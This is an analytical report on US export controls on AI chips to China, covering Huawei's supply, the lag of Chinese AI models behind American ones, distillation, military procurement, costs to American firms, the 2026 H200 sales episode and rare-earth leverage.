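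McGuire had feared much larger sales of Nvidia chips to China. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year until at least 2028. At 8-bit precision, those chips would provide about 6 million petaflops, more than three times the high estimate for Huawei. Actual sales have been tiny by comparison, partly because Nvidia has found it hard to offer a chip that both the US and Chinese governments accept.

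The shortage at home also limits Huawei's exports. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the company was exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, and Malaysia has been considering the 910C for a national AI programme. But that month Huawei postponed a full international launch because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

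Foreign customers who can't buy Huawei's AI chips may be able to rent access to them. Huawei plans to offer its Ascend 950 cluster cloud service outside China from 30 November, two months after its launch in China (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026). Renting lets Huawei build a foreign customer base without shipping many chips, but Chinese developers can't use any capacity it rents to foreign customers.

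## Whether scarce chips slow Chinese AI models and military use

Huawei supplies only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have stayed close partly through efficient methods, but also by learning from American models and using foreign chips. The United States is now trying to block the last two.

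### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so this gap is a fair proxy for the Chinese lag.

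The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports a longer one. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compares when American and Chinese models reached the same ability. V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

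DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
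| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but both models score close to perfect, so the test leaves little room to show a difference. V4 does much worse on the puzzles and on PortBench, whose questions are not public, so developers can't train for them. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which reduces the risk of bias. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and outsiders can't check results on unpublished questions.

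Lags of four months and eight months are also closer than they look. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* why such figures vary. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, and a Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an American one, so the lag depends on which American model it is compared with. If American models score 150 in August and 154 in November, and a Chinese model scores 152 the following March, the lag is seven months from the weaker American model or four from the stronger one. Fitting a smooth trend line, as CAISI does, avoids having to choose between them.

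Stanford University's AI Index 2026 concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with DeepSeek's R1 briefly matching the best American model in February 2025 and Anthropic leading by 2.7% in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The comparison uses Arena scores (Fortune, 2026). Arena users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of a score means little. If the best model scores 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the scoring formula implies that voters prefer the American answer 56% of the time. The difference is small, but many voters ask everyday questions that don't need the best model.

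The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures match the gaps that the index's previous edition reported on tests of knowledge and programming at the end of that year, so part of the apparent narrowing comes from a change in what was measured.

The gap between Chinese and American models on public benchmarks shrank further during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth that month on the index of the testing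 company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model.

Hacking tests from the summer show a larger difference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get those results. CAISI also warns that K3's overall hacking score is very uncertain because it comes from the V8 test alone.

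### How a small gap survives a large difference in compute

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. Two years later, a version of DeepSeek V3 scored 137 even though it was trained with roughly a sixth as many calculations, because developers had learned to get more out of each one.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 explains some of the methods. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment, which cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth. DeepSeek did much of it with 8-bit numbers. Because the Nvidia H800 chips it used had slowed connections, like the A800, it also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. Training took 2,048 of these chips about two months. The famous cost of $5.6 million covers only the rental value of the chips for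 that time, not the earlier research and experiments.

A simple model shows how a developer with far fewer chips can stay close. Suppose a model's capability depends on the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that new methods reach both countries at once. If American developers have R times as much compute, efficiency improves by a factor g each year, and Chinese compute grows by a factor h, then Chinese developers match an American model after

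lag in years = ln R / ln(g × h)

The table assumes that efficiency triples every year (g = 3).

| American advantage in compute | Chinese compute grows fourfold a year | Chinese compute doubles each year | Chinese compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 20 times | 14 months | 20 months | 33 months |

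A fivefold American advantage in compute puts Chinese models only eight months behind if Chinese compute keeps growing quickly, but more than twice as far behind if it stops growing. If American compute keeps growing after Chinese compute stops, the advantage widens and each new American model takes longer to match. An eight-month lag today could therefore grow much longer.

Efficient methods don't give Chinese developers a lasting advantage over American developers, who can use the same methods on more chips. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods.

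Distillation can shorten the lag further. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. According to Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (2026), US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts think this is not the only reason for their progress. A company that relies on distillation always needs a better model to learn from, so it can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead.

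Many of the best Chinese models also ran on American chips from the start. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using banned chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his statement that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

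Kratsios made these claims in a social media post, and "likely" leaves room for doubt about what the chips in Thailand did. But the technology publication The Information also reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). If so, K3 is poor evidence that China can build such models without American hardware, and its development shows at least as much about how easily a Chinese company could get round the controls.

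### What Chinese developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, a technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years at no more than 20%. Lin said serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

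Lin's point about customers follows from arithmetic, although developers that are behind have an obvious reason to blame their equipment. Suppose an American company has 500 units of compute, a Chinese one has 100, and each uses 40 to answer users' questions. That leaves 460 and 60 units for training and research, so the American company's fivefold advantage becomes almost eightfold. If demand doubles and each uses 80 units to answer questions, they have 420 and 20 left, a ratio of 21 to 1.

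Demand is growing in China too. More than 700 million people there had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate reported in the state-run Global Times (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Training also increasingly consists of running models, because developers let a model attempt the same task many times and reward the attempts that succeed. And the models are getting larger. Moonshot's flagship grew from about 1 trillion parameters in 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later.

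Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert whom Tao interviewed, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time because large training clusters are expensive. He thinks China can match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available.

### Which models Ascend chips have trained

A company can ease its chip shortage by using Huawei's Ascend chips to answer users' questions (inference) and keeping its Nvidia chips for training. Analysts quoted in Tao's article say Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks.

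Huawei has also trained large models on its own hardware. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips, and a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000. Training Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion word fragments took about 10²⁵ calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per fragment. That is roughly three times as many as DeepSeek V3 took. The Chinese company iFlytek also trains its language models on Ascend, and in January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator trained entirely on Ascend. These examples show that large-scale training on Huawei's chips is possible, but none of them has been China's leading language model.

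DeepSeek had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train the successor to R1 on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for running the model.

Reports about DeepSeek V4 conflict, partly because they don't separate running a model from training it. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project, lists support for V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. A Huawei customer can therefore run V4, but this isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's chips. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks without a serious failure, whereas a fault in a chip running the model affects only a few users.

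### The first effects of losing rented chips

In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe (Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The new American rule on remote access took effect two weeks later. According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. KIberblick calculates that in that case its next flagship, Kimi K4, would not arrive until mid-2027.

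Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as competitive as before. If a Chinese company's models are each four months behind at release and it releases one every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten between releases and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. The national gap would widen by less because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

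Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. The delay began before the chip rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of it, but the same source said the rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, better design will have made up for some of the missing compute.

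Tao cites a CNBC report that scarcer Nvidia chips and less distillation could make Chinese AI models fall further behind through 2027. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is only what unnamed people expect, and operators already serving Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. If Chinese models do fall further behind, the chip rule will be only part of the cause, and its effect will be hard to separate from that of reduced distillation.

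### Whether the controls pushed China towards open models

Restrictions can also change what kind of AI China develops. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that cutting off foreign technology raises the value of models that anyone can adapt and run locally. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to work on it themselves. The counts cover the five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

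Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers assigned to China and by 0.012 among those assigned to the United States. The increase for China amounts to one extra copy a week for every seven projects. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software to account for changes that affected all Chinese programming.

The weakest part of the design is how it identifies Chinese developers. Jin and colleagues assign every fork made from hour 0 through hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours cover three-quarters of the day, including the working day in India and Europe and the whole morning in New York. If programmers everywhere worked around the clock and reacted equally, this split would make the Chinese increase look three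 times as large as the American one. That alone wouldn't explain a twelvefold difference, but the two groups are too mixed to say how much of the increase was Chinese.

The timing of DeepSeek's V3 release is another problem. The model came out about three weeks after the December 2024 export rule, and a popular new Chinese model would have led to more copying with or without the rule. Comparing language-model projects with other software doesn't remove this effect, because the release affected language models in particular. With only four events, one such coincidence can greatly affect the result.

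Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese research on doing AI with less compute, such as shrinking models and speeding up their answers. But they measured the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on the subject, not the share of each country's AI research devoted to it. Suppose a tenth of AI papers in both countries are about efficiency. If China's total grows from 1,000 papers to 2,000 and America's from 1,000 to 1,200, the difference in efficiency papers rises from zero to 80, although neither country has changed its priorities.

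The article reports only an association, and its design cannot establish cause. China was promoting open-source software before the chip controls, and small developers have commercial reasons to give models away. The controls probably made releasing models openly more attractive, but nobody has shown by how much.

### What chips Chinese forces buy

The stated reason for the 2022 controls was military, and the Chinese military's needs are very different from Moonshot's. In 2022 Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 public contracts that military units and state defence companies had awarded in 2020. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The contracts predate the controls on AI chips, so they show what Chinese forces preferred when they had a choice.

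Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had kept buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the United States restricted their export. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works with the military and is on the Entity List, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. In 2025 Reuters found that researchers linked to the military were still citing the A100 in patent applications, while also using Huawei's Ascend chips.

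These records understate military demand because the armed forces don't publish their secret purchases. The records also don't show whether a given chip entered China before or after the ban. Purchases of six chips at a time are very hard to stop because the chips could come from old stock or fit in a suitcase.

Chinese forces also don't have to train their own large models. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers, and that the company was supporting military and intelligence operations. Running such a model takes few chips. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters is stored in 4 bits. Ten chips with the memory of an Nvidia H200 or a Huawei Ascend 950DT would barely hold it, and two ordinary eight-chip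 servers would leave some memory for the computation.

If China's armed forces wanted 20,000 AI chips a year, that would be about 2% of the roughly one million that Huawei may have made in 2026. The government could easily meet this demand by giving the armed forces priority, and the shortage would then fall on civilian companies. Public records don't show that they have such priority, and units that bid for a handful of Nvidia chips don't seem to be drawing on a central reserve. But Beijing could give them priority quickly in a crisis.

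National scarcity is more likely to affect the military through the quality of the models it can use. If the best Chinese model is eight months behind, a Chinese officer who relies on it has the same lag, however many chips the army has. That lag could matter a good deal in hacking, where K3 did much worse than the best American models. Chip controls would hardly affect a research unit with 16 chips, but they could limit a military operation that needed hundreds of thousands, such as analysing surveillance footage from a whole region during a war.

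## What the restrictions cost the United States and its allies

Sanctions usually impose only small, short-lived costs on the countries that use them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that these countries often target small economies or a few firms whose business their own companies can do without. The study cites research on German companies that found little sign of harm. China is a much more important customer for American chip companies, so the usual finding may not apply.

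### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

Crosignani and colleagues collected the dates on which the Commerce Department put Chinese organisations on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They used a commercial database to find the American firms that supplied those organisations. They compared each supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

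In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% on average, adjusted for movements in the wider market. That was a one-off loss in value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of annual profit, they expected the suppliers' combined profits to be about $6.5 billion a year lower.

The total is a rough estimate. The statistical range for the fall up to two days after a listing is 1.5% to 3.8%, which would put the total between about $80 billion and $200 billion. The calculation also assumes that large suppliers lost the same percentage as small ones. If the large ones depended less on China, the true total is lower.

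After a listing, suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower and their workforce 6.6% smaller than one would expect from comparable firms. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level. Banks gave them smaller term loans at higher interest rates and for shorter periods. There was no clear change in the suppliers' investment in plant and equipment.

The harm to these suppliers was neither small nor especially brief. In the three years that Crosignani and colleagues followed them, the suppliers found no new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods.

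The 8.6% may still overstate the national loss, because sales can shift from one American firm to another. Suppose two American firms each sell 100, and one stops supplying an unlisted Chinese customer, which then buys 5 from the other. The firms now sell 95 and 105, a gap of 10, although their combined sales haven't changed. Crosignani and colleagues also left out 17 suppliers whose share prices had fallen more at a later listing than at the first. They report similar but noisier results with those firms included.

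### Research at thirty chip companies

Lost sales would do more lasting damage if they led American firms to cut research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked for such cuts at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. It grouped the companies by whether managers had told investors that the controls affected the company, and compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of rules.

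After Huawei's listing in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised their research spending by about 30%. After the October 2022 rules, affected companies raised theirs by 68% and unaffected companies by 27%. CSIS found no case after the 2019 listing in which managers reported that the controls had reduced innovation.

This is good evidence that research didn't collapse, but it doesn't rule out harm from the controls. The companies affected by the 2022 rules were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Without the controls, they might have raised spending by 68%, or by 90%. The index is also from September 2024, so it leaves out any company that had shrunk too much to be included by then.

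The two studies are compatible, because a company can lose a market and still have enough money for research. Crosignani and colleagues measured sales, jobs and credit at suppliers in many industries, mostly before the AI boom. CSIS measured research in one industry that had plenty of other customers.

### Nvidia and the toolmakers

Nvidia has lost more potential sales than any other chip company. *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, gives revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters for fiscal years ending in late January.

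| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China and Hong Kong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The Chinese figures include gaming chips and chips that a Chinese company bought for a data centre abroad. If China had kept its 19% share in fiscal 2026 and other customers had bought as much as they did, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion there, or $27 billion more than it did. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, called China a $50 billion opportunity, according to Fortune.

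That $27 billion is a loss only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips. Suppose it can make 100 chips, China wants 20 and everyone else wants 95. If sales to China are banned, Nvidia loses five sales, not 20. If everyone else wants 110, it loses none, though it may get a lower price with fewer bidders. When Nvidia (2025) announced its results that November, Huang said that AI chips for cloud companies were "sold out".

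Chips made specially for China are harder to redirect. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and parts the company had promised to buy. Nvidia also told investors to expect $8 billion less H20 revenue in the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its total revenue still rose that quarter, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion.

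Nvidia's research doesn't seem to have suffered either. In the quarter to July 2026, the company spent $7.1 billion on research and returned $26 billion to shareholders, so it isn't short of money for research (Nvidia, 2026).

Toolmakers expected heavy losses from the October 2022 rules. Applied Materials told investors it would lose about $2.5 billion of sales in its 2023 fiscal year, and Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. But Applied's sales rose slightly that year, to $26.5 billion. In 2024 China provided 37% of its revenue, up from 28% in 2022, because Chinese plants that make older chips were buying so many machines.

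Those orders may have postponed the cost. Chinese toolmakers have already taken a large part of their home market for etching and deposition machines, and a factory that has tuned its process to a Chinese machine has little reason to switch back. American and allied toolmakers also have fewer alternative customers than Nvidia does.

### What allies gained and lost

When only American firms stop selling, foreign competitors can take their place. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies outside the United States sold more after the United States put their Chinese customers on its lists, and the effect was stronger for companies in allied countries. ASML was one of the companies that gained, until the Dutch government restricted its exports too.

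*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for ITIF, models what would happen if American chip firms lost all their sales to China at once. They would lose about $77 billion in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain about $62 billion of that, and firms in mainland China only $9 billion. The actual controls are much narrower, so $77 billion is not an estimate of their cost. But American firms want allies to adopt the same rules because allied firms could otherwise take the sales they lose, which also gives allies a reason not to adopt them.

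Allies have also suffered from Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico.

### The H200 in 2025 and 2026

The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 by the score used in US export rules, which had kept it out of China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The chips go from Taiwan to China through the United States, where they are inspected and the government collects a 25% tariff.

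Beijing was already discouraging purchases of American chips. In summer 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials pressed Chinese companies not to buy it. Nvidia received licences for the H20 that August but had earned only about $60 million from sales under them by early 2026. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

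By May 2026 Washington had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing hadn't formally approved the imports (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)).

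On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives most of the available delivery figures.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| American allowance | up to 100,000 chips per company |
| Delivered to several large internet companies | about 10,000 chips each |
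| Stored in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval | about 600,000 chips |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to July 2026 | under $0.9 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

Nvidia's revenue is consistent with the deliveries but not with the Hong Kong stockpile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $3.3 billion would buy about 110,000 chips, or roughly 10,000 for each approved company. If the licensed sales had included all 600,000 chips in the stockpile, Nvidia would have received at most $5,500 for each. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, or may have recorded them as something other than licensed sales to China. The 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), may also be wrong.

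Beijing was holding back imports of these chips, although Chinese companies wanted more than they got and would have paid a great deal for them. In October 2026 a university's purchasing record listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $62,000) each, and one quote for an eight-chip server was roughly three times as high as a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026)).

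The episode had little effect on Nvidia. In the quarter to October, the company took in $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. It had forecast $108 billion, assuming no data-centre chip sales in China, and would have beaten that forecast even without the sales it made there.

### Rare earths and Chinese pressure on Washington

China can also withhold things other countries need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week.

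Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software to China, among other things. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July, Washington also said it would allow H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal over magnets.

The larger confrontation came in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the ownership rule for subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China added five more metals to its controls and announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which would require a licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but at the end of October he and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended its October controls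 for a year, while the United States suspended the ownership rule, halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and paused new port fees on Chinese ships.

China's pressure met most of the conditions for successful coercion. It did severe damage quickly, and few other suppliers could help. The demand was limited, since Washington had to give up only a month-old rule, which would have cost Applied Materials about $600 million, or 2% of its sales, in the following fiscal year. The promise of relief was credible because both sides suspended their measures together and either could reinstate its own.

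Washington didn't give up its controls on chipmaking tools or on Nvidia's best chips, which it presumably valued more. It is harder to say whether Chinese pressure led Washington to allow the H200. Trump announced this a few weeks after the truce, but Huang had lobbied for it for months. China made concessions too, so researchers would probably classify the truce as a negotiated settlement. Still, the truce is one of the clearest cases of a rival getting the United States to withdraw an export control.

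### How leverage runs out

A threat to withhold something loses force as the target finds substitutes. Even if the target is sure that refusing will bring the sanction and complying will bring relief, the threat works only while the damage is greater than the value the target puts on the disputed policy. Suppose a cut-off would do damage of 50 today, and substitutes reduce that by 15% a year. The threat works for five more years if the target values the policy at 20, but for only one if it values the policy at 40. Carrying out the threat gives the target a stronger reason to look for substitutes. If the damage then shrinks by 30% a year, the threat works for two years instead of five when the policy is valued at 20.

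Leverage from controlling a supply can last for years. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine, built up stocks and learned to use less. Its dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. The United States and its partners are now paying for new mines and magnet factories, which should reduce China's leverage over them too.

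The same is happening with chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term but have made its push for independence more urgent. Beijing has gone further by refusing the H200, so Washington can't pressure it by threatening to withhold that chip. Alibaba and Tencent may still depend on Nvidia, but that gives Washington little influence over Beijing if Beijing is willing to let them go without the chips they need.

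Chips are also a poor means of pressure once the buyer has them. Suppose half of China's computing power comes from Nvidia chips that last five years. If sales stop, a fifth of those chips wear out in the first year, and China loses 10% of its computing power. If Chinese companies rented the same chips abroad, Washington could cut off the whole 50% at once. But since November 2026, American rules have restricted renting too.

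### Whether to sell or to withhold

The best argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is about the long run. Chinese developers who use the chips write their programs for CUDA, and each program makes it harder to switch. If the learning-curve argument is right, sales to China also deprive Huawei of useful practice. Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei could build a complete alternative in China and later sell it worldwide. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

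The case for withholding chips rests on China's current shortage of computing power. FDD argues that this shortage is now the main limit on Chinese AI, and that the controls were meant to slow China's progress rather than stop it. On this view, each chip sold gives Chinese developers computing power that they can't get elsewhere and can use for years, whatever Washington decides later. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have a combined capacity of about 1.2 million petaflops at 8-bit precision. That is between two-thirds and more than three times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei may have made in 2026.

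The two sides disagree mainly about how many Chinese chips each American chip replaces. An H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If selling 100,000 H200s to China meant that Huawei sold 200,000 fewer 950DTs, China would gain no computing power and Huawei would lose those sales. If Huawei's sales didn't change, China would gain the full computing power of the H200s.

| What to measure | Result that favours selling | Result that favours withholding | Late 2026 |
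|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for Ascend chips | Huawei has unsold chips | Huawei sells all it can make | Huawei can't meet demand |
| Ascend sales lost for each H200 sold | Two or more | Close to none | Probably close to none |
| Beijing's import policy | Companies may buy freely | Beijing protects Huawei's market anyway | Beijing limits imports |
| Developers' choice of software | They stay with CUDA when they can buy Nvidia chips | They move to Huawei's software anyway | Little evidence |
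| Nvidia's capacity | Nvidia has chips to spare | Other customers would buy them | Strong demand elsewhere |
| Chinese AI models after losing foreign chips | They keep pace | They fall further behind | Too early to tell |

For now, these facts favour withholding Nvidia's chips from China. Huawei sells every AI chip it can make, so more Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's computing power, and Beijing's rules for state-funded data centres guarantee customers for Huawei whatever Nvidia does. The argument for selling would become much stronger if Huawei and its suppliers solved their memory and production problems and had chips left over, but Beijing would then have even less reason to let Nvidia back in.
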